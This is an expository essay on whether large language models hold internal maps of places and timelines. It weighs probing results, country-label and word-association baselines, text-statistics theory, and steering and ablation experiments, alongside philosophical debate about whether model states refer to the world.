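According to Williams, the computer scientist Anders Søgaard uses such correspondences to answer the octopus argument. On this view, people's use of words reflects the world they share, so relations among a model's internal states may mirror relations among things closely enough to show which state goes with which thing.

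The distances between Madrid, Rome and Cairo show how this could work. Madrid is roughly 1,400 kilometres from Rome and 3,400 from Cairo, and Rome is roughly 2,100 from Cairo. Three unlabelled dots can be matched to the three cities in six ways, but if the gaps between the dots have the same proportions as these distances, only one match preserves them. If the cities formed an equilateral triangle, all six would work. Real geography is irregular, so an accurate layout of thousands of places should fit the globe in just one way. A layout with typical errors of several hundred kilometres would be less helpful, because it could be used to distinguish Europe from South America but not Leeds from Bradford.

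There is some evidence that models trained on text and models trained on images develop similar internal geometry. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a comparison by Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard of 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. A linear function could map the internal states of one kind of model onto those of the other, and larger models had more similar geometry.

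Bender and Koller had already considered a similar challenge from translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. They admitted that such systems would seem to contradict their conclusion if they became as accurate as ordinary ones. They answered that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding. A sceptic can likewise say that any success at matching shapes, including matching a layout of cities to the globe, might not require understanding.

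Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree with the octopus argument, but they also deny that matching structure is enough for reference because, as Newman's objection holds, correspondences between structures are too easy to find. The Qwen model learned an accurate map of locations that researchers had made up. If the towns of a real region happened to have the same arrangement, the map would fit them perfectly but would not be about them.

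The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for an internal state to be grounded in something. The state must carry information about that thing through a suitable causal connection, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

For Lisbon, the causal connection could run from surveyors who measured its latitude, through atlases, to people who wrote about the city and then to the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to how most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near any. Williams sees a difficulty in such indirect links because people constantly write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is near the writer. The difficulty seems smaller for latitude. Lisbon is at 38.7°N wherever the writer is, so text written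 anywhere can carry that information.

A probe can support the condition about information, but it cannot show why training kept the state that carries that information. To test that, researchers would have to track the latitude direction through training and find out whether it survived because it helped the model give true answers. In a blog post about the final paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that further training for factual accuracy is the most straightforward way to meet the condition about why a state was kept. They suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone may be enough in tightly constrained domains, such as board games; geography in ordinary text is much less constrained than a game like Othello.

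One reader of the post objected that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour, and asked what the difference was. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a controller's states also refer to something, if only modestly. They do not think reference implies a mind, understanding or consciousness. They also leave out communicative intent, which Bender and Koller include in their definition of meaning. A model's state could therefore refer to Lisbon even if the model never means anything by the word.

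Richer training data would not settle the question of reference either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the recordings. The network would have a far more detailed picture of the world than a language model, but it too would have learned only from records of people's contact with things. They conclude that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

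Probes cannot test a more recent argument from Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025). In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, they hold that language models get round the grounding problem by using content that people have already connected to the world. In their mathematical framework, people have a direct link to the world through experience, while a model has only human text to learn from and a human reader to interpret its output. The framework deliberately leaves out the model's statistical workings, so even a perfect map in the activations would not change its conclusion. Whether this omission is a strength depends on whether one thinks that what happens inside a system can affect what its words refer to.

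### If the probe argument fails

If the decoded coordinates turned out to come from country labels, or if no model ever used them, that would remove one counterexample to the claim that there is no structure behind the predictions, but it would not prove the claim.

A model that stores a country for each town has more than sequences of words. It may store the same label for "Lisbon" and "the Portuguese capital", which share no words, and use that label to answer questions in phrasings absent from its training data. Marcus's objection that a store of facts is not a map is therefore different from the objection that a model only stitches text together, and evidence for the first does not establish the second. A model could also lack a map of the Earth and still keep track of an Othello board.

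A probe may fail even if the map exists, because researchers fitted the probe to the wrong property, as they did at first with the Othello network.

Reference does not depend on having an accurate map. Someone who thinks Perth is just outside Melbourne is still referring to Perth, or they could not be wrong about it. If indirect causal links and a history of selection can make a model's states refer to a city, they could do so even if the model does not encode the city's location.

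## Whether the decoded layout holds more than word associations and country membership

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the concern that a probe can produce a convincing world map, as theirs did, even if the model represents only which country each place is in. A language model probably has a feature for each country that is on for places in that country and off for all others. A probe could turn these features into coordinates by giving each a suitable weight.

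### A map made of country labels

Suppose that an activation has only three numbers. The first, $n$, is 1 for places in Norway and 0 elsewhere, and $e$ and $s$ do the same for Egypt and South Africa. If the training places in the three countries have average latitudes of 65°N, 27°N and 30°S, the probe will learn

$$\text{latitude} = 65n + 27e - 30s$$

A linear probe can score a high R² on latitude even when the activations encode only each city's country. Tested on Tromsø (70°N), Oslo (60°N), Cairo (30°N), Aswan (24°N), Johannesburg (26°S) and Cape Town (34°S), such a probe could place both Norwegian cities at 65°N, both Egyptian ones at 27°N and both South African ones at 30°S. Its R² would be 0.99, even though the activations for Oslo and Tromsø would be identical.

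All the geometry in this map comes from the coordinates the researcher supplied. The activations for the three countries are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are all equally far apart, so nothing in the model puts Egypt between Norway and South Africa.

Leaving a whole country out of the fitting tests whether the probe relies on country membership. If the training data contain no Egyptian places, the country feature $e$ is always 0, and the penalty on large weights keeps its weight at 0 too. The probe then puts every Egyptian town at the average position of the training places. But if the model has a latitude axis, a probe could learn it from other countries and apply it to Egypt.

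Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on all six datasets, leaving out one block at a time. The table gives the average proximity error for Llama-2-70B. An error of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | Block left out | Error with the block in the fitting data | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
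| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

When a country is left out of the probe's training data, the error for that country more than doubles but stays far below chance, so separate country labels cannot be the whole explanation. The probe still placed these countries in the right direction from the others, though not in the right place, and Gurnee and Tegmark saw this as "weak evidence" that it had found something the model had learned. They added that the model might have labels at several levels. For example, the probe could learn a weight for an "in Africa" label from places in Kenya and Nigeria, which would shift its predictions for Egyptian towns towards Africa even if it had never been trained on a place in Egypt.

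Larger models did not do much better on countries the probe had not been fitted on. The error was 0.170 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.164 for the 70-billion-parameter model. If larger models had a more accurate common geometry, it should have helped most with these countries.

The probe for the United States is stronger evidence that the layout holds more than country membership. Every place in that dataset is in the same country, so country labels explain none of the R² of 0.864 that the largest model reached. But state labels could explain much of it, and the probe's error also rises for a state left out of its training data. The evidence therefore rules out a model that stores nothing finer than countries, but not one with labels for continents, countries and states.

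The probe does almost as well when a century is left out of its training data. This result is consistent with a timeline, but a system with only word associations might fill the gap just as easily, because the missing century has neighbours on both sides and the words people use about an era change gradually.

### How far word associations go

Researchers had drawn maps from word associations long before large language models. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together". They measured how similar the contexts of the 50 largest US cities were in newspaper text and, without supplying any coordinates, placed cities with similar contexts close together on a plane. Positions along one axis correlated with true longitude at 0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper, and positions along the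 other correlated with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44. The averaged guesses of 28 students, who marked the cities on a blank sheet, correlated with both at about 0.8. The method gave no way to distinguish a correct map from one with north and south reversed.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, used linear probes to predict the locations of 3,527 cities. The language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 did not do significantly better than Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings from 2013. A static word embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it. Average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres, which is often accurate enough to identify the continent.

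Gurnee and Tegmark used far larger models, but they did not test static embeddings on their own data. Barenholtz (2026) did so in *World Properties without World Models* for the world places and the historical figures, using the same kind of probe and the same split between fitting and testing. The input for each name was the average of its words' vectors, with no network processing the name. For "Mount Etna", it was the midpoint between the vectors for "mount" and "Etna".

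These averages gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on places and 0.42 to 0.57 on years of death, depending on the set of embeddings. But an average of word vectors represents a place only crudely. It cannot distinguish two places named Boston, and if a name includes "mount", the average also reflects what that word means in other contexts. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. Each vector is trained to predict which other articles are linked with its article and which words appear around links to it. The next table compares these entity vectors with language models on the items that have one.

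| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The R² for decoding years of death from Wikipedia2Vec's fixed vectors is statistically indistinguishable from the R² for Llama-2-7B. For places, the fixed vectors match Pythia's R². R² alone therefore gives little reason to say that Pythia has a map and Wikipedia2Vec does not.

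Pythia has the same R² as the entity vectors but half their median error in kilometres. R² squares each error, so a few very large errors can lower it a lot. Pythia's predictions are probably fairly close for most places and very far off for a minority, perhaps those with names it has barely learned, whereas the entity vectors are moderately wrong about most places. For a typical place, both language models are much more precise than the entity vectors.

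The entity vectors also had three advantages. First, each vector already stood for the right entity, whereas a language model has to work out the entity from its name. Second, the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the places dataset. Third, their training text included links between articles. An article about a village often links to its district and neighbours, which indicates the village's location more directly than ordinary word association does. Barenholtz accepts the first two points and presents the entity vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough to reproduce most of the probe's performance once a system has the right referent.

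### What the country alone is worth

To see how much of the score depends on fine detail, Barenholtz built a predictor that takes each place's true country and guesses the average position of the training places in that country. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any Llama-2 model. A similar predictor given each person's century reached an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

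A high R² on the world dataset is therefore weak evidence of a detailed map. To measure detail, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true positions, then correlated the remainders. Country labels alone score 0 on this measure. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia and about 0.05 for GloVe, one of the sets of static embeddings. When Barenholtz replaced each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for its country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, so the differences the probe predicted between towns in the same country made its latitude estimates less accurate overall.

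Within centuries the correlations were weaker still, at 0.12 for Llama-2. But that figure does not favour century labels over a timeline. Consider a model with a continuous but blurred timeline, on which errors are equally large in every century. If $s$ is the share of the variance that lies within groups, the correlation within groups should be about

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 s}{R^2 s + 1 - R^2}}$$

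Only 0.4% of the variance in year of death lies within centuries. For Llama-2, with an R² of 0.78, the formula gives 0.12, the value Barenholtz measured. It gives 0.10 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe, compared with measured values of 0.10 and 0.05. When typical errors are about a century, even a smooth timeline will barely order people who died in the same century.

For places, the same calculation gives weaker support for a map. About 4% of the variance in latitude and 3% in longitude lies within countries, so a blurred map with Llama-2's R² should give within-country correlations of about 0.48 and 0.42. The measured correlations, 0.35 and 0.23, are clearly lower. The decoded layout separates places within a country less well than a blurred map would, as one would expect if the probe relies partly on country labels.

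Barenholtz's next experiment shows that this lumpiness comes at least partly from the probe. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country. A new probe trained on what remained had an R² of 0.01 or less, because nearly all the variance in position lies between countries. But it ordered places within their countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2, and 0.47 and 0.49 in Pythia.

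Telling countries apart could reduce the original probe's error far more than ordering towns correctly within a country, which affects only a few per cent of the variance. With country information removed, the new probe could be fitted to the remaining detail. Its correlation of 0.55 means that it accounted for about 30% of the variation in latitude within countries, which is well above zero but far too little for a detailed map.

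Some of this detail overlaps with word associations. When Barenholtz removed whatever averaged word vectors could predict, in addition to country labels, Llama-2's correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of the ordering within countries remained. Province labels might produce this remaining order, and so might the richer associations in entity vectors, which Barenholtz did not remove in this experiment. For dates, the same step almost eliminated the correlation within centuries, which fell from 0.13 to 0.03.

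Barenholtz did not analyse the United States dataset, where the same Llama-2-7B had an R² of about 0.80, or a correlation of roughly 0.9 within a single country. The two results are compatible because the United States is very large, so an error of 300 kilometres matters much less there than in Belgium, and because a probe for one country does not have to fit other countries with the same weights. Testing the word vectors and the entity vectors on the American places would be an easy and informative check, since country membership could not improve any of the predictions.

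### Leaving out a continent

When one country is left out, its neighbours usually remain in the fitting data, so Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time. Every input then failed to predict location. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.89 on both coordinates to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. A negative R² means that the predictions were worse than always guessing the mean. The entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68, and GloVe scored −0.52 and −0.89. With the Americas left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, almost halfway around the world.

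This looks like strong evidence against a map, but a model with a perfect globe could fail in the same way. Take places on the equator and suppose that the activation for longitude $\lambda$ is $(\cos\lambda, \sin\lambda)$, a point on a circle. Fit a probe to places at 0°, 90°E and 180°, whose activations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The only formula that fits all three is

$$\text{longitude} = 90 - 90\cos\lambda$$

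A place at 90°W that was left out of the fit has the activation (0, −1). Its first number is 0, so the formula puts it at 90°E, 180 degrees away. The activation's position on the circle determines the longitude exactly, but a linear formula fitted to one half of the circle doesn't work on the other half.

That explanation does not work for latitude, because height above the plane of the equator rises steadily with latitude. A probe that had learned this axis from four continents should do reasonably well on the fifth, yet Llama-2's median latitude error for Europe was 34 degrees, about the difference between Paris and Dakar. Either the model has no common axis for latitude, or it has one and the probe relied on country and regional labels that fitted the training places better. Removing country information before fitting the probe, then testing it on a new continent, would help to decide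 between these.

Tests on held-out periods are more informative than their overall score suggests. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five blocks by year of death and left out one block at a time when fitting the probe. Llama-2's R² was only 0.19, mainly because of the first and last blocks, where the probe had to predict dates outside the range it was fitted on. On the three middle blocks, each a little over two centuries long, the median errors were 133, 108 and 97 years, compared with 101 for random splits of the whole dataset.

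But GloVe shows the same pattern. Its errors on the middle blocks were 174, 156 and 183 years, compared with 174 on random splits. A probe on static word vectors also loses little accuracy when two centuries are missing from its training data, so the tiny loss that Gurnee and Tegmark found for missing centuries is not evidence of anything beyond word associations. Llama-2 is more accurate than GloVe throughout, but leaving out centuries adds little error for either model.

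### Text statistics as the source of a map

People who think the model has an internal map can accept nearly all of this. A language model learns only from text, so any map it has must come from the statistics of text. Finding the same geography in simpler statistics shows where the map came from, but that origin doesn't make the map inaccurate.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out how this could happen. They assume that the chance of two names appearing near each other in text depends on the distance between the places:

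$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j \, C(d_{ij})$$

$P_i$ and $P_j$ are the frequencies of the two names, $P_{ij}$ is the frequency with which they appear together, and $C$ is a function of the distance $d_{ij}$ alone. If each name appears in one passage in 10,000, they would appear together by chance once in 100 million passages. $C$ might be 50 for neighbouring towns and close to 1 for distant towns.

Static word embeddings learn vectors that approximate the logarithm of $C$ for every pair. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced items, the main components of these vectors are waves. The first few vary slowly along the timeline or across the map, and later ones oscillate faster. Just as sine waves can add up to almost any curve, a linear probe can add these waves to make a straight scale of years or degrees, using the faster ones to refine the rough order given by the slow ones.

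They derive a bound on the squared error of a probe that uses the first $r$ components. The bound shrinks in proportion to $r^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map, so halving it takes twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that their probe's ranking of places improved much faster than its predicted coordinates as they gave it more components.

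One of their results addresses the worry about country labels. They looked at the leading principal components for the 48 contiguous US states, in word embeddings and in a language model's activations. The components varied smoothly across the country, much as the theory predicted. Principal components are computed without coordinates, so this geography could not have come from a probe. Unrelated labels, like the three in the Norwegian example, would not produce this pattern. At least among US states, the model's own activations put neighbours close together.

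The arrangement does not depend on names appearing together, either. When Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from Wikipedia's word statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" link each month to its neighbours. They expect the same of geography, where the use of thousands of words varies by region.

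People may learn some of their geography this way too. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) used the fictional cities of Middle-earth. Statistics on which cities appear together in Tolkien's books predicted their positions on his map, and people who had read the texts placed the cities much as people who had memorised the map did. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) argues more generally that a geographical map does not strictly require spatial computation or a dedicated spatial memory. Most people would accept that a reader of Tolkien has a map of Middle-earth, even though it came from words.

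The reply succeeds against anyone who treats "statistics" and "map" as alternatives, as Gurnee and Tegmark do in their abstract. Barenholtz acknowledges that the results do not show that language models necessarily lack internal models of the world.

If a layout learned from co-occurrence is a map, then GloVe has one too, though it is blurred, and the probing results no longer show a difference in kind between large language models and a method from 2014. A difference in accuracy remains. Barenholtz got an R² of about 0.5 on places from Llama-2's token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, and the model's layers raise it to 0.88. By the standard that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set for a "learned" world model, only that gain counts in the model's favour.

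The theory also supports a map only as far as word association follows distance, and borders weaken that link. Malmö in Sweden is about 30 kilometres from Copenhagen and 500 from Stockholm, but it shares a language, a government and a football league with Stockholm. Liétard and colleagues found that cities in the same country had more similar vectors than cities in different countries in every model they tested. Text statistics will therefore tend to produce a layout in which cities clump by country, which is roughly how the decoded map of the world looks.

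### Places that do not match their descriptions

Accuracy on ordinary places cannot show whether the decoded layout holds more than word associations and country membership, because places near each other are usually described in similar words. Barenholtz proposes testing items whose location or date differs from what their names and associations suggest.

Barenholtz examined the words behind the static map by measuring which ones had vectors most similar to the names of places farther east, west, north or south. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", western ones to American universities such as Purdue and Baylor, and southern ones to "dengue" and "Madagascar". These associations suggest which places the map would misplace. It should put Barbados, with its British spelling, parliament and cricket, east of its true longitude of about 60°W. It should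 also put the Falkland Islands and French towns on Réunion, in the Indian Ocean, too far north.

A good test would be to take the few hundred places that the entity vectors misplace most badly and check where the language model puts them. A single example such as Barbados would prove little, because texts about it also mention the Caribbean and hurricanes, so a good entity vector may put it in the right place too. If the model has only a richer record of the same associations, its errors should be smaller but point in the same direction. If it has positions that do not depend on those associations, the directions should be unrelated. The comparison would have to allow for the fact that all linear probes tend to pull their predictions towards the mean.

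A border town like Malmö could help distinguish a map from country labels. A model with only country labels would place Malmö in the middle of Sweden, while one with a map would place it next to Copenhagen. But this test can't distinguish a map from word associations, which would also place the two cities together because people write a great deal about the bridge between them.

The closest existing experiment tested models' answers rather than their activations. *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf, 2024) asked models for the direction from one city to another. In half of the 14 questions, the positions of the surrounding states, countries or continents suggested the wrong answer. For example, Toronto is slightly south of Portland, Oregon, although Canada is mostly north of the United States. Llama-2-70B answered 7% of these questions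 correctly and 89% of the others. GPT-4 scored 33% and 86%.

The misleading questions were also harder because the differences in latitude could be small. Toronto is only about 200 kilometres farther south than Portland, which is well within the typical error of a decoded position. But a model that relied on an imprecise map would still be right about half the time on such close comparisons, far more often than 7%. Llama-2's mistakes were systematic and matched the relative positions of the larger regions.

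Even this does not show that the model lacks a map, because people make the same mistakes. In a 1978 experiment, most people in San Diego thought that Reno was to the north-east, though it is to the north-west. The psychologists concluded that people remember how states are arranged and work out the positions of cities from that, and Nevada is mostly east of California. A layout of regions with towns loosely attached is a poor map, but it still has spatial structure at the level of regions.

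Newer models do better but still show the bias. On a 22-question set from the same group, Truong and colleagues report 70% accuracy on the questions where regions mislead, and 100% when the question included the cities' coordinates. The models could compare positions they were given but did not reliably compare the ones they had stored.

Nobody has yet decoded the positions of Portland and Toronto from a model's activations while it answers such a question. If the decoded positions put the two cities in the wrong order, the bias is in the layout. If the order is right but the model still answers wrongly, the layout is better than the answers suggest. Barenholtz's largest model was Llama-2-7B, from 2023. Running the same comparisons on current open-weight models, with entity vectors as the baseline and whole continents left out, would also show whether the detail within countries has increased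 since then or only the country labels have become more accurate.

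## Whether the model's answers depend on the decoded coordinates

Causal interventions are the most direct way to test whether a model's answers depend on the positions a probe decodes. Davis's displaced-city test would rely on mistakes a probe happened to make, but with an intervention the researcher can choose which mistake to introduce.

### How to interfere with a running model

The smallest target for an intervention is a single neuron. Roughly, each neuron in a feed-forward layer computes a weighted sum of the activation it receives, then adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. To ablate a neuron, researchers set its value to zero and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. This shows which predictions the neuron helps with, but not what it contributes to them. To pin a neuron, they hold it at a chosen value whatever the input. If the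 model gives later dates as they raise that value, the neuron has a graded effect on dates, which ablation could not have revealed.

Steering adds a list of numbers to the whole activation. The smallest change that raises a decoded latitude by $\Delta$ degrees is

$$h' = h + \Delta\,\frac{w}{w \cdot w}$$

where $h$ is the activation and $w$ holds the probe's weights. With the weights 24 and 16 from the earlier two-number example, $w \cdot w$ is 832, so raising the latitude by 10 degrees adds about (0.288, 0.192). A place with the activation (0.5, 1) then moves from 28°N to 38°N. The probe is bound to register this move, but the model's later layers may ignore it.

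In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. The model produced the copied activation itself, so it is less likely to disrupt the model's processing. But the activation contains everything else the model had computed at that point, as well as the location.

A steering experiment can fail even if the activations contain the property. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, showed that a small added list $v$ changes the probability of a concept by about

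$$\sigma(Jv)\;\times\;\sigma(r)\;\times\;\mathrm{Corr}(r, Jv)$$

Here $Jv$ is the resulting change in the score of every token, and $r$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations $\sigma$ and the correlation weight each token by its probability. Suppose the concept is "Argentina". The first factor is small if the added list hardly affects the output. The second is small if the model's initial probability for "Argentina" is close to 0 or 1. The third depends on whether the scores move in favour of "Argentina", and it can be negative.

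In four models with seven to nine billion parameters, the output was sensitive to only about 1% of the available directions, and these varied with the context. Directions from linear probes affected the output 37.6% more than random directions did. Directions found by a simpler method, subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it, affected the output 90.4% more than random ones. A failed attempt to steer with a probe's weights is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property the probe decodes.

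### Neurons that respond to places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. In Llama-2-7B, they found one in layer 19 whose value had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

They then gave the model the title and creator of a famous work, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed this neuron's activation at a range of values. Llama-2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so its next token gives the decade. For all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book, changing this one neuron could change the predicted decade.

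This was their most direct evidence that something aligned with a probe affects an answer. But three works are a small sample, and the researchers pinned the neuron on every token, including the final "19". Pinning it there may have made certain digits more likely when the model wrote the date, without changing what the model had retrieved about the song. Pinning the neuron only on the title would test this.

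For the ablations, Gurnee and Tegmark ran the model on Wikipedia articles and zeroed two space neurons and two time neurons, one at a time. For each neuron, they listed the ten passages where the loss rose most. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The largest rise was about 2.25, which means that $p$ fell to roughly a tenth of its value before the ablation.

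All ten passages for one space neuron were about climate. In seven of them, the next token was a Köppen climate classification code, either "Aw" for tropical savanna or "Am" for tropical monsoon. For the other space neuron, the next token was "Europe" in five of the ten passages, including one that described Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

The two neurons probably don't represent latitude or longitude. Tropical climates occur near the equator, so a neuron that responds to tropical climates will also correlate with latitude. One of the passages described a "rather dry tropical savanna climate" just before the code, so the model could have predicted "Aw" from those words without any information about the place's location. Quito would be a useful test because it is almost on the equator but is 2,850 metres up and mild all year. A latitude neuron should respond similarly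 to Quito and to a hot lowland city near the equator, such as Belém, while a climate neuron should respond to them differently. Judging by its effect on "Europe", the second neuron seems to represent a region rather than a coordinate.

The time neuron is just as hard to interpret. When the researchers ablated the neuron that had shifted the decades, only two of the ten worst-affected tokens were digits of a year. Most of the others were words in album and song titles. Ablating a neuron for recent popular music would have this effect, and that neuron's value would also correlate with release dates. But ablating a neuron that encodes time could affect titles too, since knowing the period may help a model work out which album a passage is about. The ten most extreme cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Comparing the average rise in loss on dates with the rise on other words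 would be more informative.

### Moving cities in GPT-Neo

Chen and colleagues changed whole activations in two fairly small models, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters and DeBERTa with 1.5 billion. They fitted probes for coordinates at intermediate layers. They also trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the activations at the last layer. Then they changed a city's intermediate activation in small steps:

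$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}$$

$L$ is the probe's error in locating the city, and each step changes the activation in the direction that reduces this error fastest. The classifier became more accurate as GPT-Neo's decoded locations improved, and less accurate when the researchers reversed the steps. Random noise made no difference.

They also moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but it still answered Japan. Random damage would be unlikely to favour one continent over another. But the classifier is in effect a second probe that the researchers trained to identify countries. The result therefore shows that the change at the intermediate layer carries through to the last layer in a geographically sensible form, but not that GPT-Neo uses that information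 to answer anything.

To test whether the model's answers depend on the decoded coordinates, Chen and colleagues examined GPT-Neo's next-word predictions. They gave the model a city's name followed by "is located in the country of", and changed the activation of the name's last token at layer 12 over 80 steps.

| Measure | Change when moved towards the true location | Change when moved away |
|---|---|---|
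| Accuracy | +0.0018 | −0.4959 |
| Share of cities with the right country in the top five | +0.0035 | −0.6984 |
| Average score of the right country | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

The researchers mislabelled some of these numbers in a figure caption, which lists +0.0035 as a result of moving the city away and −0.4959 as a result of moving it closer. In their main text, both small gains come from moving the city closer, and both measures fall to nearly zero when it moves away. The two large drops must therefore belong in the last column.

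The gain in accuracy is about two more correct answers per thousand cities. It is consistent, averaging 0.0019 over 100 runs. Chen and colleagues conjectured that it was so small because the model was already close to the best it could do. Their own figures make this doubtful. If accuracy fell by 0.496 to near zero, it must have started at about 0.5, so GPT-Neo was getting about half the cities wrong. Some of those errors may come from the scoring, which counted only the first token of a country's name and would have marked "the United States" wrong. Even so, if the model used the decoded position to find countries, correcting that position should have fixed far more than two answers in a thousand.

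The collapse in the other direction looks like much stronger evidence, but it has a rival explanation, which is that the researchers had damaged the activation in general. Moving towards the true location has a natural end, where the probe's error reaches zero. Moving away need not have one. Suppose a linear probe starts with an error of 5 degrees, and each step shrinks or enlarges the error by a tenth, as can happen when the steps follow the squared error, one of the two error measures that the researchers used. After 80 steps towards the true location, the error is about 0.001 degrees. After 80 steps away from it, the error is

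$$5 \times 1.1^{80} \approx 10{,}000 \text{ degrees}$$

No place on Earth has such a latitude, and the model's later layers would never have received an activation like this in training.

The model's wrong answers could help separate the two explanations. GPT-Neo should have named a country near the city's new position if it had come to represent the city there, but it might have produced anything if the activation was simply broken. Chen and colleagues reported how often the model was right, but not its wrong answers. They also reported the comparison with random noise only for the classifier, not for next-word prediction.

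The usual control is to add random vectors of the same length as the deliberate change. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes this control for an experiment on which language a model writes in. This control is rather lenient, because most random directions have little effect on a model's output. A stricter control would move a city's activation just as far along another meaningful direction, such as population, and check that the model still names the right country.

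Moving an activation in a straight line can disrupt the model's answers even when both endpoints are natural activations. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" in Llama 3.1 8B, where the activations for the seven days form a loop. Moving an activation along the loop took the model's answer through the days in order. Moving it in a straight line across the inside of the loop made probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. If the activations for cities form a globe, as jacob_drori's probes suggest they might, a straight line from Tokyo to Buenos Aires would likewise cut through the inside of the globe.

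### Moving dates

The evidence for dates is better. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) looked for directions that predict the model's own answers, whether or not those are true. A direction that also predicts the model's mistakes is more likely to be one that its answers depend on. The paper used partial least squares, which finds a few directions in the activations that vary as closely as possible with a chosen quantity. In Llama-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, seven directions accounted for 91% of the variance in the birth years the model gave.

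They then added multiples of one direction at a time to the activations. With the activations unchanged, the model answered correctly that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. As they pushed further along the fifth direction, its answer changed to 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012. Pushing the other way changed the answer to 1882 and then 1880, where it stayed. The first direction, which was most closely related to the answers, steered them less smoothly. Pushing backwards along it gave 1619 and then, with larger changes, 1888 and 1815.

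Heinzerling and Inui computed the rank correlation between the size of the change and the number in the answer, using 100 new items for each property. It was 0.84 for birth year but only 0.55 for longitude. Longitude is at a disadvantage on this measure because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific.

Some of these directions may have more to do with large numbers than with people or places. When the researchers pushed the activation for Zittau, a small German town, towards a larger population, the model's answer rose from 40,000 to 10 million after the first step. Further steps raised it to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the world.

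Changing a birth year also moved the model's answers about the year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. A coherent timeline should behave like this, since a death cannot precede a birth. But the changes also affected unrelated quantities. In Llama-2-7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the targeted property and 0.53 for the others. The difference was wider in the 13-billion-parameter model. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may keep many quantities on one shared scale from small to large. An experiment that raises a city's decoded latitude and gets a higher latitude in reply might therefore only have made the model favour larger numbers.

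Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, reused Llama-2-7B and Gurnee and Tegmark's songs, films and books. Modell fitted a curve through the activations instead of a straight line, which gave each year from 1950 to 2020 its own vector to add to the activations. A curve is probably the better choice, since *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the activations for years in Llama-3.1-8B as a helix.

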